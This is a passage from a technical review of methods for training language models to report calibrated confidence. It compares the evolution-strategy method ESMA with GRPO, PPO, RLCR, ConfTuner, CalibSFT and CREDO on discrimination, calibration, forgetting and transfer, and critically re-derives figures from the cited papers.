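A more likely explanation is that, before ESMA training, the 3B model had already learned many answers but failed to give them in a form that the marking program accepted. It initially scored seven points lower than the 1.5B model from the same family, which would be odd if the scores reflected only knowledge. ESMA also raised its accuracy by 11 to 16 points on three other sets of short factual questions. Better use of the keyword format or fewer refusals would produce such a general gain. Checking a few hundred of the original model's rejected answers by hand could test this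 explanation.

Correct answers marked wrong create apparent false alarms, so the untrained model's d′ of 0.29 may be too low. But these marking errors are probably not the main source of the improvement, because GRPO raised the same model's d′ to 0.87 while its accuracy stayed at about 35%. The 1.5B model's result is almost free of this problem, since its d′ rose by 0.73 with hardly any change in accuracy.

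### Which weight changes produce the gain

ES changes almost every weight, but many of the changes may be useless. To find out which ones matter, Park and colleagues subtracted the original weights from the trained ones and ranked the differences by absolute size. They then added only the largest changes to the original model and measured its d′ again.

| Changes applied | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
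|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Largest 10% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| All | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The largest 10% of the changes produced about 75% of the gain in the 1.5B model, and slightly more in the other two. Most of that came from the largest 5%. When the smallest changes were applied first, they had almost no effect until about 60% had been applied, and d′ rose sharply only when the final 30% were added.

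Park and colleagues suggest that a specialised subnetwork for metacognition may exist. They found that the influential weights were distributed fairly evenly over all layers and component types, so any such subnetwork would have to be spread throughout the model.

Much of this pattern could arise without a subnetwork. Suppose the changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, as sums of random noise tend to. The largest 10% of changes then account for 44% of the sum of the squared changes, the largest 30% for 78% and the smallest 60% for 13%. If the useful part of the training is also spread over the weights as a bell curve, and the effects of individual changes add up, each group's share of the gain should match its share of that sum, so the smallest 60% would contribute little of the gain.

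The observed 75% is well above 44%, so the simple model doesn't explain everything. Diminishing returns could explain some of the gap, because d′ in the 1.5B model had already peaked when 40% of the changes were in place. Two useful controls would be to apply a random tenth of the changes and to swap the largest changes between weights of similar size. Park and colleagues report neither. They also choose the important weights only after training all of them, so the experiment doesn't show that training only a tenth of the weights from the start would save effort.

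### Damage to other abilities

Changes that don't improve the trained task may still harm other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. With ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 generations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling with further training and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

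Abdi and colleagues also compared how much each method changed the weights. About 95% of GRPO's changes were smaller than one millionth, whereas ES changed most weights by more than that. After 500 updates, the ES model was roughly a thousand times as far from the original as the GRPO model, measured by the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes. They conclude that large, dense updates probably cause the forgetting. They acknowledge that they measured forgetting on only one earlier task and that a population larger than 30 would reduce the randomness.

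Dense updates are consistent with the patching result, because ES can change nearly every weight while a minority of the changes produce most of the benefit. This combination is worrying because much of the movement puts other abilities at risk for little gain. If that risk comes from the model's distance from the original, keeping only the largest tenth of the changes would not remove most of it. Under the bell-curve assumption, the patched model would still be about two thirds as far from the original as the fully trained one.

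Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain why ES moves so far. Most weights behave like the second weight in the toy example. They have almost no effect on the reward, so the program pushes them up or down at random in each generation. For such a weight, the typical total change is

α × √(G / N)

where G is the number of generations. Over 500 generations, the total squared distance in two real models grew at a rate within 4% of this prediction. The result applies to almost the entire model, because the part of the movement that improves the task is tiny by comparison. GRPO follows the reward more directly and leaves most of these weights alone.

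To measure the side effects, Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on four tasks in turn: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no reading questions. They trained it for 100 ES generations on each task, then tested its general knowledge on MMLU. The typical change per weight in the table is calculated from the formula, and the last row uses ESMA's settings.

| Training so far | ES generations | Typical change per weight | MMLU with ES | MMLU with GRPO |
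|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Countdown | 100 | 0.0014 | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| + Mathematics | 200 | 0.0019 | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| + Chemistry | 300 | 0.0024 | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| + Reading | 400 | 0.0027 | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| ESMA | 750 | 0.0024 | not tested | not applicable |

ESMA runs for many more generations, but its learning rate is lower, so its predicted movement is about the same as the ES model's after the third task. By then, the ES model had lost 2.9 points on MMLU. That loss is only a rough guide to the damage ESMA might do, because the formula predicts how far a model moves rather than how much harm results, the models differ in size and training, and the chemistry questions may themselves have caused some of the loss.

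The damage also depended on which ability was tested. On IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, the ES model gained 2.2 points over the four tasks and the GRPO model lost 1.3. Forgetting of earlier tasks was much clearer in a second model, Llama 3.2 3B. With ES, its Countdown accuracy rose to 37.4% after training on that task, then fell to 20.3% after training on the other three. With GRPO, it rose from 37.8% to 40.3% over the same stages. This comparison used only one run of each method.

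More generations made the forgetting worse. Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B for either 100 or 300 generations per task. When they trained a separate model for each of the four tasks, 300 generations gave higher accuracy on all of them. But when they trained one model on all four in turn, the longer version lost far more of what it had learned earlier. Stopping early could therefore limit the forgetting. Using more variants could also help, since by the formula four times as many would halve the typical chance movement, though each generation would take four times as much computation.

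These results help explain why Qiu and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. They used KL divergence, a measure of how much a model's output probabilities have changed, and found that ES departed less from the original model than GRPO did at a similar reward. But they measured it only on prompts for the task they had trained the model on. Hoy and colleagues also found a smaller divergence for ES on Countdown after training on Countdown, but on other tasks ES changed the model more. For example, training on mathematics shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 with ES and 0.01 with GRPO. The size of these shifts varied considerably between runs, but their direction fits the theory, because random movement affects all tasks, not just the trained one.

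### What ESMA's own tests cover

Park and colleagues did not test ESMA models on MMLU, IFEval or any similar measure of general ability. Their evidence on forgetting is the accuracy they report in tests of whether better confidence reports carry over to other questions.

These figures are reassuring for the 3B and 7B models, which became more accurate on all three other trivia and search-question sets and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The 1.5B model lost 1.5 to 2.3 points of accuracy on each of these sets, and one or two points in Chinese, Korean and Spanish. This consistent decline could be mild forgetting, but it could also occur because the joint reward does not encourage correct answers once the model says No.

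Park and colleagues tested retention more directly by teaching the 1.5B model facts about invented events, which raised its accuracy on questions about them to 51.6%, and then running ESMA on ordinary trivia. Accuracy on the invented facts was still 51.1% afterwards, so ESMA did not erase what the model had just learned. But all these tests use short-answer questions about facts or science, so they don't show whether an ESMA model still writes, programs or follows complicated instructions as well as before. Such a check seems most necessary for the small 1.5B model.

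All of these ESMA results come from Park and colleagues. Hoy and colleagues, Abdi and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues tested ES on mathematics, reasoning and similar tasks, so their results are independent evidence about the training algorithm but not replications of ESMA. Park and colleagues have released their code, and the 1.5B run needs little enough compute that another group could repeat it several times with different random seeds, testing general ability before and after each run.

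## Supervised and reinforcement learning alternatives

Unlike ESMA, most methods for training models to report confidence use backpropagation. They differ mainly in what they score and how the model expresses its confidence.

| Method | Training signal | Form of the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or No labels | Whether the model's own answer was right | Yes or No to the meta question |
| Calibration fine-tuning | Whether the model's own answers were right | A probability |
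| R-Tuning | Whether the model can answer the training question | An answer or a refusal |
| ConfTuner | Squared error, averaged over all possible confidence tokens | A written percentage |
| RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) | Correctness minus squared error | A written number |
| Rewarding Doubt | A logarithmic reward | A written number |

### Labels made from graded answers

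The simplest method uses the grade on the direct question as the label for the meta question. It trains the model to say Yes if its answer was correct and No otherwise. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B this way on TriviaQA, adapting the experiments behind P(IK). They graded new answers for every batch so that the labels stayed current as the model changed. The run lasted about 30,000 steps of eight examples each.

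If q is the probability of Yes, the supervised loss is −ln q when the label is Yes and −ln(1 − q) when it is No. This is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed. The average loss is lowest when q equals p, the chance that the answer is right, so training on these labels pushes q towards p rather than towards 0 or 1, as the joint reward does.

Supervised training raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.40. The model answered No far more often, which lowered the false-alarm rate from 50% to 18% but also lowered the hit rate from 58% to 30%. Its raw alignment was 62.0%, less than one point above the score for always answering No. Accuracy dropped by four points, which the loss did nothing to prevent because the labels concern only the meta question.

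The supervised model's loss trains the probability of "Yes", but Park and colleagues don't report an AUROC for it, so the test may understate what the model learned.

They do report it for calibration fine-tuning (Kapoor et al., 2024), which also trains a model on graded answers to make its confidence match its accuracy.

| Model | Training | ECE | Type 2 d′ | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
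| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 80.4% | 0.20 | 67.2% | 42.9% |
| | Calibration fine-tuning | 7.8% | 0.43 | 69.9% | 41.8% |
| | ESMA | not reported | 0.93 | 75.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 73.3% | 0.29 | 60.1% | 35.7% |
| | Calibration fine-tuning | 2.1% | 0.41 | 64.0% | 37.0% |
| | ESMA | not reported | 1.02 | 75.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 61.0% | 0.64 | 67.6% | 50.4% |
| | Calibration fine-tuning | 3.7% | 0.77 | 70.9% | 51.8% |
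| | ESMA | not reported | 0.94 | 74.7% | 60.7% |

Calibration fine-tuning nearly eliminated calibration error, but its AUROC gains at the three model sizes were only a third, a quarter and a little under half of ESMA's. This supports Park and colleagues' view that calibration and discrimination are separate targets.

The ECE values for the untrained models are inconsistent with their accuracy and AUROC. The 1.5B model is right 43% of the time, so it can be overconfident by at most 57 points on average, yet its ECE is 80.4%. For the same answers, an ECE that high would require the model to be much more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, which its AUROC of 67% rules out. The other two untrained models have the same problem. The ECE values must therefore come from different answers, different marking or a different measure of confidence, and Park and colleagues don't explain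 which.

The paper also gives no ECE for ESMA, so the comparison shows that calibration fine-tuning is weaker at discrimination but not which method is better calibrated. ESMA would probably have the worse ECE. If training pushed every value of D, the confidence from the Yes and No tokens, to 0 or 1, ESMA's ECE would equal the share of mismatched reports, about 30% for all three models. The actual values of D are less extreme, so the true ECE could be lower. Someone with graded answers could also correct D after training by replacing each value with the accuracy observed at that value.

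R-Tuning, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to answer the questions it can and refuse the others. Park and colleagues applied it to the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B. Average precision, the ranking score used in the R-Tuning paper, rose from 14.7% to 92.8%. But d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24, which would mean that the model claimed knowledge more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

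That negative d′ is weak evidence because it depends on very few replies. The published figures imply that the trained model answered Yes to the meta question only about four times in 1,000. Accuracy also halved, from 43.0% to 21.2%. R-Tuning teaches refusal on the direct question and never trains the model on the meta question. The fair conclusion is that learning to refuse did not teach the model to answer a separate question about its knowledge. R-Tuning's raw alignment of 78.5% is higher than ESMA's 68.9%, but the model would have scored slightly higher still by always answering No.

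### A scoring rule over confidence tokens

Yes or No labels don't train a model to state a percentage. Earlier methods that did so needed a target percentage for each answer, such as the agreement among several samples. ConfTuner needs no such target because it scores all the percentages the model might have written.

The model first answers the question. At the point where it would write its confidence, the program reads the probability qᵢ of each number i from 0 to 100 and computes

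loss = Σᵢ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model gives a probability of 0.7 to "90" and 0.3 to "40". The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.615. If training makes the two numbers equally likely, the loss falls to 0.485. The program never has to pick a number, so backpropagation can work on the loss directly.

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and also tested them on four other datasets, which cover trivia, school mathematics, questions that need implicit reasoning, and questions based on common misconceptions. The last column shows the average result on those four.

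| Model | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 4% | 23% → 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63% → 42% | 31% → 25% |
| Ministral 8B | 68% → 10% | 38% → 21% |

The method worked well for Llama and Ministral, and much of the improvement carried over to other questions. But Qwen still had an error of 42 points on the training dataset, and its error on school mathematics hardly changed. Although the expected loss is lowest at the number closest to p, training may not reach that number.

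ConfTuner also trained models on percentages and then asked them for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. Its method still had the best AUROC of those it compared, so what the models learned was not tied to writing numbers.

### Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward

RLCR uses Damani and colleagues' reward, which combines correctness with a Brier penalty, while *Rewarding Doubt* uses a logarithmic penalty. In both, the model writes its answer and a numerical confidence.

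In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They trained it on mathematics problems and tested it on eight mathematics datasets and eight others, mostly factual questions and reading comprehension.

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
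|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 34.4% | 71.9% | 46.9% | 65.7% |
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 31.5% | 73.2% | 51.5% | 64.2% |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 14.5% | 82.4% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 16.9% | 81.1% | 24.0% | 69.9% |

Rewarding correctness alone made the model more accurate in mathematics but worse calibrated elsewhere. Both calibration rewards more than halved the calibration error in mathematics and raised AUROC by about ten points. They also helped outside mathematics, but stated confidence still differed from accuracy by 24 to 31 points.

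This version of Rewarding Doubt first trains the model for correctness and then trains only its confidence. Because the second stage doesn't train the answers, the logarithmic reward can't encourage the model to answer wrongly on purpose.

In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) independently trained the same model with RLCR on the same source of mathematics problems. Over three runs, they found an average ECE of 15.9% and an AUROC of 83.1%, close to Wang and colleagues' figures, although the test sets differ. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower than with the correctness reward alone, whereas Wang and colleagues found it 1.2 points higher. RLCR therefore seems to reliably improve the model's reported confidence, but its effect on accuracy is small and could be positive or negative.

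### Why written confidence bunches at a few numbers

Both groups published in September 2026 and found that reasoning models repeatedly state the same few high confidence values. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three models, and fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%. Confidence was also clustered at high values for wrong answers, and training with RLCR did not remove the pattern. On a harder mathematics test, the RLCR model's accuracy fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

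They trace the problem to the way reinforcement learning explores. A model can only learn from numbers that it actually writes. If πᵢ is the probability of writing number i, the average push on that number's score is

πᵢ × (average penalty − penalty for number i)

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right but writes "95%" 999 times in 1,000 and "40%" once. The expected Brier penalty is 0.54 for "95%" and 0.24 for "40%", but reinforcement learning pushes the model towards "40%" with a strength of only 0.001 × 0.30, or 0.0003. Supervised training on the target "40%" would push with a strength of 1 − πᵢ, or 0.999, which is over 3,000 times as much before accounting for any difference in learning rates.

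ConfTuner's loss also gives only a weak training signal to confidence numbers that the model is unlikely to produce. It calculates exactly the average that reinforcement learning estimates by sampling, which removes the sampling noise but not this weakness. The weak signal might be why Qwen improved so little, although Li and colleagues' ECE results alone can't confirm it.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response this target:

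target = ½ × share of the 50 responses that are right + ½ × correctness of this response

If 20 of the 50 are right, the target is 70% for a right response and 20% for a wrong one. Since 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100%, the researchers drew equal numbers of examples for each target value. On wrong responses, they trained the model only on the confidence, so that it would not learn to copy bad reasoning.

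Starting RLCR from this model lowered RLCR's ECE from 14.5% to 8.6% in mathematics and from 31.2% to 18.2% elsewhere. AUROC rose by four points in mathematics and two elsewhere. CalibSFT also improved ECE and AUROC, in and outside mathematics, for each of the four other reinforcement learning methods in the study. The supervised stage alone was not enough, because it lowered AUROC outside mathematics from 65.7% to 61.2%.

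The results don't fully support Wang and colleagues' explanation of why the CalibSFT stage is needed. They write that AUROC did not rise during an RLCR run and that the model had not learned to distinguish right responses from wrong ones. But on their mathematics tests, RLCR without CalibSFT scored ten points above the untrained model. The bunching seems to limit what RLCR can learn but not to prevent it from learning.

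### Reading confidence from two tokens

Fan and colleagues attribute the problem to having the model write its confidence as a number. Sampling that number adds noise. If the best report is 70% and the model writes 60% or 80% at random, the average Brier penalty rises by 0.01. Sampling also prevents backpropagation from calculating how a small change in the weights would improve the number, so training can only score the number after the model has written it.

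The CREDO method adds two new tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and computes the confidence c with the formula for D, using these tokens in place of Yes and No. It is trained differently, by minimising (c − t)², where the target t is halfway between the correctness of the current answer and the average correctness of eight answers to the same question. Reinforcement learning still trains the answers, giving more weight to those whose correctness differed most from the stated confidence.

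Over three runs in mathematics, CREDO had an ECE of 10.3% and an AUROC of 93.3%, and it was seven points more accurate than RLCR. On programming problems, the two methods' ECEs were too close to separate (6.4% for CREDO and 7.5% for RLCR), but CREDO stayed better calibrated in the domain it was not trained on. When the methods were trained on mathematics and tested on programming, CREDO's ECE was 13.8% and RLCR's was 22.8%. When they were trained on programming and tested on mathematics, the ECEs were 11.7% and 17.0%.

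The finer scale gives more choice over when a model declines to answer. In mathematics, RLCR's confidences allowed 15 possible thresholds for declining, and CREDO's allowed 372. When each model answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident, CREDO was right on 98.6% of them and RLCR on 95.2%.

Sampling noise accounts for little of this advantage. When Fan and colleagues replaced the RLCR model's sampled number with the average implied by its digit probabilities, AUROC rose only from 83.1% to 85.2%. They also trained a separate predictor on top of a model trained on correctness alone. In a single run, it reached an ECE of 10.6% and an AUROC of 90.2%, compared with 9.4% and 93.3% for CREDO in the matching run. A simple supervised predictor can therefore achieve most of CREDO's calibration. CREDO's clearer benefit over the predictor is its accuracy, 75.3% against 70.2%.

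Fan and colleagues argue that no redesign of the reward can remove the drawbacks of writing confidence as text. CalibSFT keeps the reward unchanged but spreads out the confidence values by changing the starting point of training. This shows that written confidence values need not bunch together, although sampling noise is unavoidable. Neither group tested the other's remedy, and they used different test sets, so their published scores are a poor basis for ranking the two.

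Both remedies use flawed confidence targets. A model that can tell its answer is certainly right should report 100%, but a target of 70% teaches it to report less. Fan and colleagues prove that mixing in the group's average pulls the optimal report towards that average, and they accept this bias in exchange for less noisy training. CREDO keeps the mixed target throughout, whereas the reinforcement learning after CalibSFT can correct the error.

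### Whether gradients can cross two contexts

RLCR, Rewarding Doubt, ConfTuner, CalibSFT and CREDO all read confidence from the conversation that contains the answer, whereas the two-question protocol gets the answer and the confidence from separate conversations. Park and colleagues give this separation as a main reason for using an evolution strategy, arguing that backpropagation can't compute a gradient across independent passes through a model.

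The claim is true in a narrow sense. Marking an answer right or wrong is not a smooth calculation, so backpropagation can't run from the Yes or No back through the mark to the direct answer. But reinforcement learning doesn't need it to. As Fan and colleagues' derivation makes explicit, the gradient for a sampled output uses only the value of its score. Applied to a direct answer y and a meta reply m, this gives

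update = (R − b) × (gradient of log P(y) + gradient of log P(m))

R is the joint reward and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. Backpropagation calculates each gradient within one conversation, and the two conversations need to share only the number R.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly and says Yes 40% of the time. Its average joint reward is 1.24. A right answer with Yes earns 2, which is above average, so the update makes both outputs more likely. A wrong answer with Yes earns 0 and makes both less likely. With q for the probability of Yes, the average push on the score of Yes, relative to No, is

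q(1 − q)(2p − 1) = 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144

so the model learns to say Yes more often. If its chance of being right were 30%, the push would be −0.096, and it would learn to say No. The update also trains the direct answer, because a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one on average. Reinforcement learning can therefore optimise the whole joint reward, including the way each conversation's best output depends on the other.

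The training signal is noisy because a lucky guess on the direct question gives undeserved credit to Yes, and only averaging over many pairs cancels this out. ES is also noisy, since it uses one score for 256 pairs to adjust billions of weights. Experiments are needed to tell which method handles noise better, but Park and colleagues' experiments show that gradient-based training works. GRPO raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.70 in the 1.5B model, and they conclude that reinforcement learning is a viable approach.

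### ESMA against PPO and GRPO

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with each method on TriviaQA. The hit and false-alarm rates follow from their published figures, and the times are for two A100 processors.

| Training | Type 2 d′ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 58% | 50% | 42.9% | none |
| Yes or No labels | 0.40 | 30% | 18% | 38.8% | not reported |
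| PPO | 0.31 | 47% | 35% | 42.9% | 6 h 11 min |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 51% | 25% | 42.8% | 16 h 15 min |
| ESMA | 0.93 | 58% | 23% | 41.9% | 3 h 48 min |

GRPO achieved about two thirds of ESMA's gain. The two trained models made false claims at nearly the same rate, and ESMA's advantage came mostly from recognising more of the answers it got right. In the 3B model, GRPO achieved about four fifths of ESMA's gain, with a d′ of 0.87 compared with 1.02, while PPO reached only 0.38. GRPO's gains partly carried over to other questions.

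Accuracy in the 3B model is harder to interpret. ESMA raised it substantially, while GRPO left it at 35.0%. If ESMA's gain came from a better answer format or fewer refusals, reinforcement learning could usually produce it too. Park and colleagues don't state which reward they used for PPO and GRPO. If it was the joint reward, GRPO missed 15 points of apparently easy accuracy gains, which suggests a weak run. If the reward covered only the match, the methods had different objectives. Either way, the comparison is weaker evidence about ES and GRPO in general than it appears from the table.

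### How fair the comparison was

For each reinforcement learning method, Park and colleagues tried three values of β, which normally penalises movement away from the original model, and reported the best result. They list a single learning rate and group size, and don't say how many settings they tried for ESMA. The match-only run and the conflicting GRPO results on Countdown showed that such settings can determine the outcome.

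The PPO run also used a simplified version of the algorithm with no critic, the part that reduces noise by predicting the expected reward, so its poor result is weak evidence about full PPO.

GRPO's group size of four may have been a particular handicap. GRPO standardises rewards within each group of outputs to the same prompt, so the four scores add up to zero. If all four meta replies are Yes, the pushes on Yes cancel out, and the model learns almost nothing about whether No would have been better. For a model that says Yes 95% of the time on some question, the chance of four identical replies is

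0.95⁴ + 0.05⁴ = 0.81

The chance would be 66% with eight replies, the number Fan and colleagues used, and 44% with sixteen. A larger group would therefore help most on questions where the model is confidently mistaken about its own knowledge, but it would also make GRPO slower.

PPO needed 1.63 times as much computation as ESMA, and GRPO needed 4.28 times as much, measured by the time each run took to reach its reported performance. These ratios depend on the software and the task. Fan and colleagues' runs generated about 152,000 responses, one eightieth as many as an ESMA run, but each could be thousands of tokens long. Training on reasoning that long at ESMA's current settings would take a very large amount of computation.

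Park and colleagues report 99% confidence intervals for ESMA's lead in d′ in the 1.5B model: 0.45 to 0.60 over supervised training, 0.55 to 0.68 over PPO and 0.17 to 0.29 over GRPO. They calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, recomputing the difference on 10,000 random resamples of the data. They don't state what they resampled, but it can only have been the test questions, because they report only one run per method. The intervals show that these particular trained models would probably rank the same way on another set of trivia questions, but they don't account for variation from retraining the models with different random seeds.

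In Fan and colleagues' repeated runs, the AUROC of methods that train confidence had a standard deviation of about one to three points. If the bell curves of confidence have equal width, ESMA's lead over GRPO is equivalent to about 5.5 points of AUROC in the 1.5B model and 3.4 points in the 3B model. The tasks and models differ, so this comparison is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the lead at 1.5B is probably real and that the lead at 3B could be partly luck. Three or more runs of each method, with larger GRPO groups and a tuned learning rate, would give a much firmer answer.

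## Whether the gains transfer to other tasks

The comparison of ESMA with PPO and GRPO used TriviaQA for both training and testing, so it doesn't show how the trained models behave on anything else. A new test can differ from the training in its question set, prompt format, language, need for reasoning or kind of confidence judgement. Park and colleagues trained models only on English TriviaQA, then varied all of these except the kind of judgement. Steyvers and colleagues varied the subject and the kind of judgement.

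### Other sets of factual questions

FreebaseQA is a set of trivia-style questions. NQ Open and WebQuestions contain questions that people typed into search engines. The table gives type 2 d′ on all three, with the TriviaQA results for comparison.

| Model | Training | TriviaQA | FreebaseQA | NQ Open | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| | PPO | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
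| | GRPO | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| | ESMA | 0.93 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| | PPO | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| | GRPO | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| | ESMA | 1.02 | 1.17 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| | ESMA | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

ESMA raised d′ in all nine new tests and beat PPO and GRPO wherever Park and colleagues compared them. The ESMA models did slightly better on FreebaseQA than on TriviaQA itself, but FreebaseQA is a mild test because the two sets are so alike, and the paper reports no check for questions that appear in both. The gain on NQ Open was between half and four fifths of the gain on TriviaQA, and the gain on WebQuestions was between about a third and just over half.

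GRPO and ESMA kept similar shares of their TriviaQA gains on other datasets. In the 3B model, GRPO kept 71% of its gain on NQ Open and 62% on WebQuestions, compared with 68% and 56% for ESMA. In the 1.5B model, ESMA kept slightly more. Transfer to new questions therefore doesn't seem to depend on using an evolution strategy. ESMA's final scores were higher mostly because it had improved more on TriviaQA.

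A higher d′ didn't always make the Yes and No reports more useful. The published figures for the 3B model on NQ Open imply these counts per 1,000 questions:

| | Right answers | Says Yes | Says Yes but is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 119 | 88 | 71 |
| After ESMA | 226 | 478 | 314 |

The model's d′ more than doubled, but its false claims more than quadrupled. Its average joint reward, which ESMA optimises, fell from 0.95 to 0.85, while always saying No would have scored 1. On NQ Open and WebQuestions, all three ESMA models had lower raw alignment than always saying No would have given them.

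The likely cause is that a threshold learned on one set of questions suits only sets of similar difficulty. Suppose a value of D, the confidence computed from the Yes and No tokens, is twice as common among the model's right answers as among its wrong ones. On TriviaQA, where the 3B ESMA model is right 51% of the time, an answer with that value has a 68% chance of being right, so Yes is the better reply. On NQ Open, where the model is right 23% of the time, an answer with the same value has a 37% chance, so No is better. The model could still separate right answers from wrong ones on the new questions, but its threshold for saying Yes did not suit them.

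### A prompt that allows "I don't know"

The gains from ESMA might also be limited to one wording of the meta question. To check this, Park and colleagues dropped the meta question and used the direct question prompt to tell the model to return "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They counted "I don't know" as No and any other reply as Yes. In the 3B model, the share of these implied reports that matched correctness rose from 59.88% to 78.07%.

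This score is a form of raw alignment, and a model can easily inflate it. "I don't know" is never the right answer to a trivia question. If correctness refers to the reply under this prompt, as the published definition suggests, then every "I don't know" counts as a match, and

alignment = share of right answers + share of "I don't know" replies

A model that always replied "I don't know" would score 100%. The formula also shows roughly how often each model declined to answer:

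| Model | Training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 38% | 14% | 48% | 52% |
| | PPO | 38% | 14% | 48% | 52% |
| | GRPO | 38% | 18% | 45% | 55% |
| | ESMA | 36% | 29% | 35% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 35% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| | PPO | 35% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| | GRPO | 34% | 31% | 35% | 65% |
| | ESMA | 41% | 37% | 22% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 50% | 11% | 40% | 60% |
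| | ESMA | 57% | 10% | 33% | 67% |

The 3B result is convincing because ESMA nearly halved the share of wrong answers and also raised the share of right ones. The 1.5B model declined to answer 15 percentage points more often, and its share of wrong answers fell by 12 points while its share of right answers fell by about 3. If it had declined that many more questions at random, its share of right answers would have fallen by about 7 points.

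The 7B result is much weaker evidence about confidence. The model declined no more often than before, so its alignment rose because it answered more questions correctly. In Qwen2.5 14B, alignment fell from 84.8% to 83.1%. After training, that model gave more right answers but declined half as often as before.

A stricter score is the percentage of questions on which the correctness of the direct answer, the reply to the meta question, and the model's choice to answer or decline under the new prompt all agree. ESMA raised this score from 31% to 46% in the 1.5B model, from 29% to 60% in the 3B model, and from 35% to 55% in the 7B model.

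Dividing the score by raw alignment gives the share of matching Yes or No reports that the new format confirmed. For the 3B model, this share was 46% before training, 59% after GRPO and 86% after ESMA. For the 1.5B model, it was 59% before training, 52% after GRPO and 67% after ESMA. GRPO's improvement in the smaller model therefore seems more closely tied to the training format. This comparison shows a clearer advantage for ESMA than the results on new question sets do.

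### Other languages

The Chinese, Korean and Spanish questions that Park and colleagues used come from MKQA, a set of parallel questions in several languages. These are the d′ values:

| Model | Training | Chinese | Korean | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| | PPO | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| | GRPO | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| | ESMA | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
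| | PPO | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| | GRPO | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| | ESMA | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

ESMA improved d′ in all six cases, but only by 0.06 to 0.28, compared with 0.73 for both models on English trivia. GRPO improved it in four cases and PPO in none. For the 3B model in Korean, GRPO reached a higher d′ than ESMA, 0.53 against 0.38.

That win depends on very few answers. The 3B GRPO model answered only 1.47% of the Korean questions correctly, or 147 in every 10,000. Its published scores imply it answered Yes for about 17 of those 147. If it had answered Yes for 12 instead, its d′ would have been about 0.33, below ESMA's.

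The Chinese results show that d′ can rise even when a model's confidence reports are mostly wrong. In the 1.5B model, ESMA raised d′ from 0.08 to 0.29, but accuracy was 5.89% and raw alignment was 8.41%. Raw alignment includes every wrong answer on which the model said No, so those answers make up at most 8.41% of all questions. The model answered 94.11% of questions incorrectly, so it said Yes and was wrong on at least 85.7% of all questions.

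Taking d′ into account, the model said Yes to about 97% of the questions, up from 93% before training. A user would see the model claim to know the answer to nearly every question, even though it answers one in seventeen correctly. d′ also depends on how often the model said No when it was right, which happened about eight times per 10,000 questions. If it had happened sixteen times per 10,000, d′ would have been close to zero.

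ESMA brought the share of Yes replies close to the model's accuracy in English but not in the other languages. The 1.5B model's share of Yes replies rose from 26% to 36% in Korean and fell from 85% to 67% in Spanish, although its accuracy was below 10% in both.

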